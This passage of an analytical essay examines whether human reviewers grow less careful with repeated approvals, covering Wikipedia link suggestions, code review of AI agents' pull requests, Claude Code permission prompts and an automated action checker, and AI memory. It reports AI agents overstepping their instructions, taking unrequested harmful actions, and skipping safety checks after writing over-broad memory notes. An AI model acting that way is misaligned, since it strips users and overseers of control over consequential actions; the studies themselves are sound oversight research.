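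The measure also falls automatically as people do more, because a single rejection removes a user from the accept-everything group and more sessions give more chances for one. Someone who accepts each suggestion with 90% probability and never improves has a 66% chance of accepting all of their first four suggestions, but a 12% chance of accepting all of their first twenty. To test whether practice helps, the analysts would need to compare the same people's early and late decisions on links that somebody else had judged.

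The established users accepted suggestions less often, which fits the idea that experience helps, but they had chosen to stay on Wikipedia and differed from newcomers in many other ways. The foundation's user tests suggest that practice could also do some harm. Ten people who tried a prototype in September 2020 understood that the software could be wrong and generally judged links well. But as they did more tasks, they focused more on the linked words and the target and less on the surrounding article, and the team worried that this could lead to weak decisions.

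### When patrollers check less

The Wikimedia Foundation's *2021 Add a Link Experiment Analysis* (2021) describes a later, larger trial of 130,179 accounts registered on ten Wikipedias between May and October 2021. The foundation randomly gave about 40% of the accounts "Add a link" and about 40% an older task, which sent newcomers to an article needing links and left them to find the links themselves. The rest got neither task and served as a control group. Among newcomers who edited, the revert rate was 23.8% in the "Add a link" group and 26.7% in the control group.

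These rates cover all the newcomers' edits to articles and their discussion pages, so they don't directly measure how well people judged the suggested links. They also leave out anyone who never edited. More people edited in the "Add a link" group, so the two rates cover somewhat different kinds of people, even though the foundation assigned the accounts at random.

Counting all newcomers avoids that problem. In the control group, 27.2% edited within a day of registering, and 20.7% made a first edit that nobody reverted within 48 hours. With "Add a link", the figures were 30.4% and 24.2%. So about 65 of every 1,000 newcomers in the control group had their first edit reverted, compared with about 62 in the "Add a link" group. The task mainly added first edits that nobody reverted, and the benefit depends on whether those edits were good or patrollers just left them alone.

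The analysts gave reasons to doubt that a low revert rate meant good edits. When an edit adds several links and most are good, a patroller may let the bad ones stay. A patroller may also remove one link by hand, which the analysis doesn't count as a revert. And some patrollers, having seen that these edits were usually acceptable, no longer checked them as closely as other edits, which could make the revert rate artificially low.

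This may have been calibrated trust, since a bad link does little harm and a patroller can do more good by looking for vandalism. But the foundation was also judging the newcomers by the patrollers' reverts, which only works if patrollers check equally carefully throughout.

Here is a hypothetical case in which the measure goes wrong. For simplicity, patrollers never revert a good edit.

| | At first | Later |
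|---|---|---|
| Link edits | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bad edits that newcomers save | 200 | 300 |
| Share of bad edits that patrollers revert | 50% | 20% |
| Revert rate | 10% | 6% |
| Bad edits that stay in articles | 100 | 240 |

The newcomers have become worse and the articles contain more than twice as many bad edits, yet the revert rate has fallen by 40%. Someone watching only that rate would conclude that the newcomers had improved and might offer the task to more people. Patrollers would then have more edits to check and might check each one even less carefully. The newcomers would suffer too, because a revert is one of the few signs they get that they accepted a bad link.

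In the launch data, new users saved about two accepted links per edit. If they had chosen links at random, about 44% of their edits would have contained at least one bad link, but patrollers reverted only 9.7% of the edits. Either the newcomers filtered out most of the bad links or the patrollers left most of them in place. Only an independent check of a sample of link edits could show which happened.

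The launch analysis also compared new users' link edits with their edits through the older task, where patrollers reverted 22 of 63 (35%). Inattentive patrolling is unlikely to explain all of such a wide gap. But the gap doesn't prove that the newcomers reviewed suggestions carefully, because someone who can only accept or reject a link has far fewer ways to damage an article than someone who can edit it freely.

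### Alarms for careless users

Before the launch, the foundation's developers had discussed how to detect users who weren't reviewing the suggestions. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Add a link* (2021) lists four possible triggers: accepting every suggestion on three articles in a row, accepting more than 90% of suggestions, spending less than four seconds per suggestion on average, and having more than ten link edits with a revert rate of at least 30%. The software could then show a warning, require a short tutorial or stop offering the task for a while.

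The 90% alarm makes more sense here than it would at the museum. When 25% of suggestions are wrong, someone who accepts more than 90% must be letting in at least 15 of every 25 bad links. But if the foundation improved the algorithm until 95% of suggestions were right, a reviewer who made no mistakes would accept 95% of them and set off the alarm.

The three-article alarm would flag many careful reviewers. If each article has three suggestions, and each suggestion has a 75% chance of being good, all three will be good on 42% of articles. A perfect reviewer would have about a 70% chance of setting off the alarm at least once in 25 articles. This might be acceptable at first, since a mistaken warning takes only a moment to dismiss. But if most careful users kept seeing the warning, they would probably learn to ignore it, as doctors do with drug alerts. The four-second alarm has the usual weakness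 of review times, and the revert alarm relies on patrollers, who may not check the edits.

The team built none of these. In late 2021 it added a much simpler rule, limiting each user to 25 link tasks a day. It had just written the same rule for a task that suggests images. MMiller_WMF (2021) explained in *Add an image* that English Wikipedia had already chosen a limit of 25 edits a day for a campaign to add photos, after some participants made many weak edits. For images too, the team had considered limits based on speed, reverts and the share of "yes" answers, but it started with quantity because that was simple.

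A daily limit caps the damage a careless reviewer can do, but it doesn't identify who is careless. With a limit of 25 articles a day and three links per article, someone who accepts everything can add 75 links, of which about 19 will be bad. Careful users have to stop at 25 articles too, so the limit seems more useful for keeping the total number of links within what patrollers can check.

At first the limit wasn't reliably enforced. On 20 December 2021, after it had taken effect, one user on Polish Wikipedia made 151 link edits. The software checked the limit only in the user's browser, so people could get around it by opening tasks in new tabs. A developer guessed that most people who did this were trying to work efficiently, and said he would have done the same. The team later moved the check to its own servers. Nobody seems to have examined whether the 151 edits were good, and one person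 could have made them carefully in a few hours.

### What patrollers complained about

Patrollers on the Arabic, Spanish and Russian Wikipedias objected to the number of edits they had to check and thought many were poor or of little value, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Structured Tasks* (2022). They also wanted a say in how the foundation measured quality, which seems fair, since the main measure depended on their own work.

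By 2025 there were more complaints. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Add a Link (Structured Task): Improvements to address community feedback* lists suggestions that link to the wrong article when two subjects share a name, and the difficulty of fixing one bad link in an edit that adds several. Some experienced editors also suspected newcomers of using the task to reach the edit count needed for extra rights. Anyone doing that has a strong reason to accept suggestions quickly, whatever they think of the links.

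Another complaint was that most suggestions were correct but added little. A link from the word "water" to the article on water goes to the right place, but hardly any reader needs it. A newcomer who checks only whether the link is correct will accept it, while a patroller who checks whether it improves the article may not. The community has to agree on what counts as a bad link before anyone can measure how often reviewers catch one.

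The Wikimedia Foundation told the communities that it had responded by letting each of them lower the daily limit, reducing the suggestions to three per article, and giving priority to articles with few links. It also raised the confidence score that a suggestion needs before the software shows it. When an engineer applied the new minimum of 0.6 to Arabic Wikipedia's stored suggestions, only about 28% passed, according to the foundation's *Community discussion about "add a link" with Arabic Wikipedia*. The other 72% had lower confidence scores but weren't necessarily wrong. By then, Arabic Wikipedia had switched the task off. Its administrators resisted turning it back on even after these changes, and the foundation left it off.

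Better suggestions and fewer links per edit probably help more than warnings to newcomers would, because they reduce the work for both newcomers and patrollers. A patroller can check an edit with three links fairly quickly and is more likely to revert it if two of them are bad.

### The English Wikipedia rollout

English Wikipedia was one of the last large editions to adopt the task. Its editors asked for a gradual release, so the Wikimedia Foundation offered it to 5% of newcomers, then 10%, 15% and 20%, as planned. This left a large group without the task for comparison. The foundation found that, on the mobile website, newcomers with the task were 33.7% more likely to make a first edit that nobody reverted, and their revert rate was 19.6% lower. They were only 3.7% more likely to come back and make another such edit.

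Before expanding the "Add a Link" task, the Wikimedia Foundation made some requested changes, including stopping the software from suggesting links to countries and letting the community restrict the task to new editors (Wikimedia Foundation, *Share experiment results for enwiki "Add a Link" experiment & rollout communication*). On 3 September 2025, it extended the task to all English Wikipedia accounts, while acknowledging that the task sometimes frustrated patrollers (Wikimedia Foundation, *Add a link (Structured task): Increase rollout on English Wikipedia to 100%*, 2025).

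An analyst then compared roughly a month before the full release with a month after it. Among registered editors with at most 100 edits, the share of edits that nobody reverted within 48 hours rose from 82.9% to 83.7%, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Product Analytics*. On the mobile website it rose from 75.4% to 76.5%, although the number of such edits there fell from 34,593 to 32,357. The analyst warned that this was not a controlled experiment, so something else that changed in September could explain the difference.

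Even if the release caused the small rise, it could mean that newcomers were making better edits or that more of their edits were of a kind patrollers barely check. The foundation commissioned the comparison partly to help experienced editors decide whether the extra burden on patrollers was worthwhile. But the analyst counted only edits and reverts, not patrollers' time, so the figures would not show whether checking links left patrollers less time to deal with vandalism elsewhere.

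In December 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation was still using reverts to check how the task was doing on the Japanese, Chinese and Urdu Wikipedias. The foundation's *Growth Team* (2025) describes the revert rates as healthy because they stayed close to those on earlier wikis. Only an increase would have triggered an investigation. If patrollers on one of these wikis had largely stopped checking link edits, the revert rate would have fallen without triggering one.

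### Two tools for adding facts to Wikidata

A wiki can also try to make each reviewer look at the evidence. Wikidata's Primary Sources Tool proposes facts from outside databases, beginning with Freebase, a collection of structured facts that Google donated. Editors click to approve or reject each one. Wikidata's page *Primary sources tool* describes a plan for a new version that would show a preview of the source and highlight the passage the fact came from, where the data allowed it. Under the plan, the software could also block the approve and reject buttons until editors opened the preview, when they were working through a list of proposals.

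This source lock would stop anyone from approving a long list without opening any sources. It would not make them read the sources, and the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment followed wrong answers even after judging the cited sources. The highlighting may be more valuable, because it makes each check faster. If the museum's volunteer saw the sentence containing "1874" as soon as she opened the preview, she would probably notice that it was about the family moving house.

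It is unclear whether editors ever worked with the lock. A request on Wikimedia Phabricator, where developers track software projects, gave no date for deploying the rebuilt tool because its grant had ended. By April 2016, a little over a hundred people had used the original version to make about 160,000 decisions on proposals, while the tool's developers had uploaded more than 14 million statements. The 160,000 figure combines approvals and rejections, so it doesn't give an approval rate. People had reviewed only about 1% of the statements, and a lock that slowed each decision would have left even more unreviewed.

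Wwwyzzerdd, a browser extension, leaves more of the work to the person. Someone reading a Wikipedia article about a book can click on the author's name, choose "author" from a list of suggested relationships, and add that fact to Wikidata. *Psychiq and Wwwyzzerdd* (Erenrich, 2023) reports that people made 111,655 edits with it between March and December 2022, and that 0.69% of them were reverted, either by other editors or by the users themselves. On 1 January 2023, which Erenrich treats as a typical day, about 1.3% of all edits made through Wikidata's ordinary web interface were reverted.

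This low revert rate is encouraging, but the tool may not be the reason for it. Only 69 people used it, and Erenrich suggests that they were among Wikidata's most active and knowledgeable editors. In many of the reverts, users were correcting their own mistakes, which suggests that at least some of them were paying attention. The extension also makes two edits for each fact, one to add it and one to cite Wikipedia as its source. If a revert typically undid only one of the two, the revert rate per fact would be about 1.4%, no better than the comparison figure.

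Like clinicians correcting notes of their own appointments, these users usually knew what the edit should say, because they had the article open and had chosen the fact themselves. But if the Wikipedia article named the wrong author, even a careful user would copy the mistake into Wikidata.

Erenrich also built Psychiq, a model that predicts what kind of thing an article describes, such as a waterfall or a business. He put its 30,000 most confident suggestions into an online game, where volunteers could accept, reject or skip each one. They accepted over 97.7% of the first 10,595. Erenrich took this as a sign that the model was performing well, but a high acceptance rate alone can't show that.

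Other evidence supports his reading. On a test set covering articles of all kinds, Psychiq's first guess matched Wikidata 84.6% of the time, and many of its mismatches were near misses, such as "literary work" for "written work". It presumably does considerably better on its most confident guesses. In a check that didn't depend on the players, Erenrich filtered out uninteresting disagreements and listed the fifty cases in which Psychiq was most confident that Wikidata was wrong. A manual review found that Wikidata was wrong in 49 of them. The suggestions were therefore probably good enough to justify the players' high acceptance rate, even if some players hardly looked at them.

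## Does scrutiny fall as people keep reviewing AI agents' work?

Programmers who use AI agents may approve dozens of machine proposals a day, so researchers can see how scrutiny changes with repetition. The agent asks for permission before it takes certain actions on their computer, and someone reviews the code it wrote when it has finished. Most of the data on these two kinds of approval is from 2026, and the largest controlled experiment comes from a company that sells such an agent.

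### Permission prompts and pull requests

Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In its manual mode, it asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The agent waits until the programmer allows or refuses the action, so programmers delay their own work when they stop to investigate.

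The finished code usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a program. The reviewer sees which lines would change and can comment, ask for changes or approve. Someone then merges the approved changes into the main program. Programmers reviewed each other's code this way long before agents existed. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* that AI is making this review a bottleneck by producing more code for people to check.

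Reviewing a pull request is fairly similar to reviewing the museum's proposals. In both cases the reviewer sees the text before and after the change, can take as long as necessary, and can usually undo a mistake later. But a pull request may change hundreds of lines, and often no document settles whether the change is right, as the obituary does for the museum. Programmers can, however, run automated tests on code, which the museum can't do for a painter's birth date.

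A permission prompt may not show what a reviewer needs to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents, and in 31 of them the prompt had shown a command without showing what it would do to the user's files. For example, a command that runs a set-up script looks routine whatever the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), prompts for file edits often include a preview of the change, but prompts for commands are far more common and tend to show the least information. Someone could therefore read every prompt attentively and still approve a dangerous command, and the damage may be permanent if the command deletes something.

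The same person may review an agent's code carefully but not the actions it asks to take. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Some of these quick approvals are sensible, because someone who will read the code later loses little by allowing an edit to it now. But they won't learn from the code that the agent opened a file of passwords while writing it.

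Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This suggests that awareness alone is a weak protection. It doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, because heavy users may be more likely both to hear of incidents and to click through prompts.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, did programming work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study was measuring.

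Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated checker, a second language model that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user, and the checker blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic reports how many commands each side caught alone, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
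| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the checker blocked and about 5% of those it allowed. If the testers and the checker had both reviewed every prompt, together they would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the checker alone. So these testers would have added little as a second check, though people might pay more attention if they saw only a few prompts.

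Testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same.

With over a thousand testers, chance can't explain the low overall rate, which has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 16%. Programmers doing their own work might not do as badly. The testers had no project of their own at risk, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. They probably just wanted to finish the task and get paid.

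The set-up also removed an advantage that programmers normally have over a checker, which is knowing what they meant to authorise in their own projects. Testers carrying out somebody else's task have much less information about what that person would authorise. Anthropic's March 2026 report, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes a test of an earlier version of the checker on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. The checker missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

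The decline during sessions is weaker evidence than the low overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so nobody observed any one person's attention falling. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when the command would appear, or whether the timing was random. If hasty testers answer more prompts, they will be overrepresented among those who see the command late.

Suppose careful testers catch 25% of dangerous commands and hasty ones catch 5%, however many prompts they have reviewed. If careful testers make up 60% of the people who meet the command early and none of those who meet it after 50 prompts, the catch rates will be 17% and 5%, matching Anthropic's figures without any change in anyone's attention. Choosing each position at random in advance, and making sure every tester reached it, would have avoided this problem. A decline in attention is plausible, since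 Parasuraman found similar complacency in flight simulators, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

The comparison also lacks a false rejection rate, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's March report partly fills this gap for the checker. The earlier version of the checker wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so the checker probably doesn't achieve its high catch rate by blocking nearly everything.

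There is no figure for how often the testers rejected harmless prompts. In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's prompts. If the testers rejected harmless prompts at that rate, their 5% catch rate late in a session would be barely higher, which is close to rubber-stamping.

An online game shows why false rejections matter. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on more than 40,000 plays of a timed game in which people approve or deny an agent's commands. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them. 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. In 45% of cases, players blocked a harmless command that clears out old build files.

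The game's players caught far more threats than Anthropic's testers did. They knew that some commands would be dangerous and met one every few seconds, and the prevalence effect would also favor them. Many of Anthropic's testers might therefore have recognised the dangerous command if they had been looking for one. (The two groups also saw different commands and may have differed in skill, so the size of the gap means little.)

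Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the agent and was about to make the automated checker, which lets agents work longer without interruption, its default. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that constant prompts don't make people behave safely. But he points out that the checker missed 11% of the commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader claim to have blocked attacks hidden in material an agent reads.

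Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. This partly answers the objection that testers had nothing at stake. But users chose their own mode, and someone handling a company's live database may choose manual approval because the work is risky. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, which may not be typical of either mode.

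The experiment is better evidence of how people usually respond to prompts than of how well they could review them. In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to the checker was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

### Approving 97% of prompts and rejecting 39% of plans

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It concedes that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve them reflexively.

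But a high approval rate can't show this by itself. If Anthropic's own checker wrongly blocks only 0.4% of ordinary actions, it must approve more than 99% of them, but that doesn't mean it isn't checking. The tester study is much better evidence of reflexive clicking, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

The March report put the approval rate at 93%. Scrutiny may have fallen since then, but the models also improved, and the mix of prompts may have changed as more users told the software not to ask again about certain commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust.

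Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans, so they are quite willing to say no. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. The user has usually just explained what they want, so they can check the plan against their request without looking anything up.

But the difference between 3% and 39% doesn't measure how carefully people read each kind of proposal. People can reject a plan because they want something slightly different, while a command to list a folder's files gives them little to disagree with. More of the plans may also have deserved rejection. Nobody has reported how many of the rejected plans were bad, or how many bad plans users approved.

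### Code reviewers who approve more over time

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of finished code. Unlike Anthropic's experiment, their study followed the same people over time. It covered 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. These people made 11,429 reviews over about seven months, ending in July 2025. The researchers divided each person's reviews into tenths, from the earliest to the latest.

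Reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their records and 42.4% in the last tenth. The share of reviews in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The rise in approval is smaller between the first and second halves of each reviewer's record, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers approved more often over time, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change.

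Approval rates rose for agents' code but not for human code, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient about all code. In January 2025, they approved agents' code less often than human code from the same projects (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, the rate for human code had fallen to 29.1%, and they were approving agents' code about 10 percentage points more often.

Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results best. They argue that reviewers with calibrated trust would have approved more while inspecting just as thoroughly, whereas the drop in comments suggests that these reviewers were inspecting less thoroughly. But calibrated trust can also mean checking less, and better code gives reviewers less to comment on, so fewer comments fit either explanation.

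The fall in comments may not be separate evidence from the rise in approval, because reviewers normally explain what is wrong when they ask for changes and often have nothing to add when they approve. The first two columns of this table follow from the study's figures, and the last is hypothetical.

| Outcome of the review | First tenth | Last tenth | Comments per review (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
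| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% | 0.2 |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | 2.8 |
| Commented only | 60.9% | 52.0% | 1.05 |
| Average comments | 1.01 | 0.79 | |

If reviewers kept writing the same number of comments for each outcome, the shift towards approval would by itself produce the 22% decline. It could also explain why reviewers whose approval rate rose most tended to cut their comments most. To show that people were reading less, the researchers would need to find fewer comments on similar code with the same outcome or, better still, more missed faults.

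The main gap, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody measured the quality of the code. All four of the agents they analyse individually received updates in 2025. When they tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the passage of time, only experience predicted approval. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, and the typical reviewer contributed just 17 reviews, too few to distinguish the two effects reliably. The comparison with human code doesn't settle the matter either, because agents may have improved while people's code stayed about the same. People may also have begun to give the easy jobs to agents and keep the hard ones, which would make human code look worse.

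Even in the last tenth, 57.6% of reviews did not approve the code. Only five of the 400 reviewers approved every time, and 52 never approved. This is far from what we would expect if most reviewers had stopped looking.

However, these figures count reviews, not pull requests. A reviewer might comment twice on a pull request and then approve it, which counts as one approval in three reviews even though the code was accepted. If every pull request ended with one approval, an approval rate of 27.9% would mean about 3.6 reviews per pull request, and 42.4% would mean about 2.4. The rise could therefore mean that agents needed fewer rounds of correction, or that reviewers gave up sooner.

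Reviewers' median response time after a pull request opened also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suggest that agents' code was waiting longer in a queue. That seems more likely than slower reading, but response time doesn't measure how long anyone spent on the code.

The evidence also varies by agent. Approval of code from GitHub's own agent, Copilot, clearly rose, by about 9 percentage points. For Devin, Codex and Cursor, which had fewer repeat reviewers, the change could have been zero. The study gives good evidence that people approve agents' code more readily as they gain experience with it, but not that they become worse at judging it.

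### Silent approval of human code

Some of what looks like fatigue with AI may be how programmers have always reviewed code. In *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024) studied pull requests from five large software projects. LGTM stands for "looks good to me", a phrase that programmers associate with superficial approval. In the study, 64.7% of the pull requests had reviews without comments.

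The researchers then read a sample of reviews and judged that superficial ones were 3.5 times as common among those without comments as among those with them. A lack of comments is therefore evidence, but not proof, of a superficial review. Programmers also made more changes after approval to pull requests reviewed without comments. But the share of related problems later reopened did not differ significantly. Most of the reviews without comments may have been of code that needed none, or reopened problems may be too crude a measure to reveal the harm.

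Reviewers also seem to be commenting less on code in general. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects used in AI research. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level on pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% on those without. If the drop came only from reviewers growing used to agents, comments on the second group should have fallen much less. But some of that group probably contained AI code that the researchers couldn't detect, and longer pull requests would also lower comments per line.

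By another measure, scrutiny of agents' code has risen. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests with no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the figure of about 14% for humans' pull requests. Projects still merged agents' code faster than human code every month. A review can be a single click, so wider coverage doesn't show that people read the code closely, but it does weaken the claim that programmers have simply lost interest in checking agents.

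### Defects after approval

Reviewers may approve more code because agents have improved (calibrated trust) or because the reviewers have stopped checking it (habituation). In the first case, the approved code should contain no more faults than before. In the second, it should contain more faults than the reviewers' earlier checking would have let through.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether scrutiny falls as people keep reviewing AI agents' work. It covers 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, which gave everyone a reason to get code approved quickly.

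Pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of pull requests that received a written comment fell, but the number rose. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 39 received a comment. Later there were about 310, of which 65 (21%) received one. The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer doubled. It looks as though people kept doing roughly the same amount of detailed reviewing, rather than losing interest, and approved the extra code without comment. If so, the problem was a lack of capacity, and encouraging reviewers to concentrate harder would not have solved it.

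The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow merged AI-written code with a bug fix than a new feature. So the extra silent approvals may have been reasonable. The automated reviewers may also have caught what people missed, or written comments may never have prevented many serious faults.

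Like reverts on wikis, these measures count only the faults that someone notices. Broken software tends to attract more attention than a wrong birth year because it stops working for its users, but a security hole or a tangled design can go unnoticed for years. Reverts per developer also rose, but more slowly than the number of pull requests, so the company had more failures to deal with even though they made up a smaller share of the work.

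In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) compared agents' pull requests with human ones on popular GitHub projects in the first half of 2025. For each merged change, they searched the next 30 days for a change that corrected it, and used human judges and a language model to confirm the match. Agents' code needed a confirmed fix in 3.68% of cases (74 of 2,012), and human code in 2.34% (95 of 4,063). In comparisons within the same project, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' code (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

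This study used the same collection of agents' pull requests as Yu and colleagues and covered much the same period. By June 2025, reviewers were approving agents' code more readily than human code, but the agents' code they approved needed fixing more often. This is evidence that reviewers' trust was not well calibrated.

This evidence is only suggestive, because the two studies selected different projects and reviewers. An earlier study found no recorded human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests, so many of the faults may have got through without a reviewer approving the code. Agents also tend to propose smaller changes, which are easier to approve. Most of the confirmed fixes to agents' code came from the agent that wrote it, so some programmers may have knowingly accepted imperfect code because they could get it corrected with little effort.

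The difference in fixes was also modest, at about 37 per 1,000 merged changes against 23, and the study didn't compare reviewers' early approvals with their later ones. That comparison would test habituation much more directly. Researchers could follow the code that each reviewer in Yu and colleagues' study approved and see whether faults became more common as the reviewer gained experience.

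## What changes when the approved edit is a rule or a memory?

When a programmer approves one command, the approval covers only that command. Approving a rule or a memory also covers cases that nobody has seen yet, much as approving a wiki bot covers its future edits.

Suppose the volunteer keeps accepting birth years from one newspaper's obituaries, and the museum's model proposes a standing rule based on that pattern. A standing rule is an approval given once that covers all later proposals of the same kind. Under this one, the software would copy that newspaper's dates into the database without her review. If she agrees and the software uses the rule 1,000 times, she gives up 1,000 chances to object. A mistaken memory can spread in a similar way. If an assistant wrongly records that she studies only French painters, it may leave other painters out of every later answer.

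Approving a rule can lead to the same average number of errors as approving edits one at a time. Suppose 5% of proposals are wrong, whether they concern one date or a rule, and the volunteer catches 80% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 separate dates, an average of 10 errors get through. A single rule has a 1% chance of being wrong and getting through. If a wrong rule spoils all 1,000 dates, the average is again 10, but the museum would have no errors 99% of the time and 1,000 errors the other 1%.

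This comparison is too kind to rules, though, because separate approvals would show the volunteer the same mistake over and over. Even if she noticed it only one time in ten, she would have a 65% chance of spotting it within ten dates and would almost certainly spot it within fifty. (If she misses it because she doesn't know that the newspaper is unreliable, she might miss it every time.)

A rule is therefore worth checking for much longer than a date. If a bad rule produces 1,000 wrong dates, each of which wastes an hour, and an hour-long check catches 80% of bad rules, the check saves time overall when more than about one proposed rule in 800 is bad.

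### What assistants save, and when they ask

In 2026, most of the main assistants don't ask users to approve each memory. The table draws on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, GitHub's documentation for Copilot, and Cognition's documentation for its programming agent, Devin.

| Product | What it saves | Notice or consent | Inspecting and deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
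| ChatGPT | Details that users ask it to remember, others that it selects, and a summary it keeps updating | Tells users when it saves a memory | Memory settings |
| Claude Code | Notes on commands, bugs and preferences | On by default; the screen shows when Claude writes a note | The /memory command opens the notes as plain text |
| GitHub Copilot | Facts about a project and personal preferences | On by default for individual plans; the command-line version asks before saving | Users delete their own preferences, and project owners delete shared facts |
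| Devin | Tips drawn from feedback in chat | Users edit, save or dismiss each suggestion | Users can switch off individual entries |

ChatGPT's notices come from OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*. Memory in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, is off until the user turns it on, according to OpenAI's *Memories*.

Devin's suggestions are true proposals, but Cognition is retiring the feature that holds them. WisdomAI, whose software answers questions about company data, has a similar approval step. The software draws business rules from chats, administrators accept, edit or decline them, and the software publishes nothing automatically.

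Users can also turn Copilot's prompt into a standing rule by choosing "don't ask again in this repo" for memory updates, so one click can approve every later memory for that project (GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*). Other people may then rely on those memories, because Copilot shares project facts with everyone who uses its memory there. Since May 2026 the prompt has shown whether an entry will be personal or shared (GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI*, 2026).

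Inspecting memories later is a limited safeguard because users have to remember to look and may not see everything. ChatGPT's memory summary, for example, can omit details. To remove a saved memory completely, a user must delete the memory, the chat it came from and any other source that contains it. According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, asking an agent to forget one of Copilot's online memories only votes it down, and users must go to GitHub's settings to delete it permanently. But asking users to approve every memory would add to the prompts they get at work, which are already too many.

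OpenAI and Microsoft recommend putting rules that a whole team depends on in instruction files stored with the project. Colleagues can then review a change to the rules as they would review code.

### Would people notice a bad memory?

No study appears to measure how well people review proposed memories or rules. The closest user study of memory controls, *What should AI forget?* (2026), measured how usable and understandable participants found the controls and how much they trusted them, but not how many wrong memories they caught.

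Wholly invented memories may be uncommon. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that most of ChatGPT's memories reflected what users had written. A more likely fault is a memory that applies a real instruction more broadly than the user intended.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents low-stakes programming chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. One agent wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A language model judged 93% of 599 such notes broader than the user's instruction.

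The researchers then loaded the notes into new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks, such as paying suppliers, where a check would have revealed a problem. Without the notes, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the check less than 1% of the time. With them, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The researchers designed these scenarios to expose this behavior, so the rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

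A person who reviewed such a note would recognise her own request and probably approve it. To see the fault, she would have to imagine the payments, which have nothing to do with the file she just deleted. Better wording wouldn't fully solve this. When the agents received the original conversation instead of a note, they still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases. Ratings of the notes' breadth also didn't reliably predict unsafe actions, so Liang and colleagues conclude that auditing the text alone is not enough.

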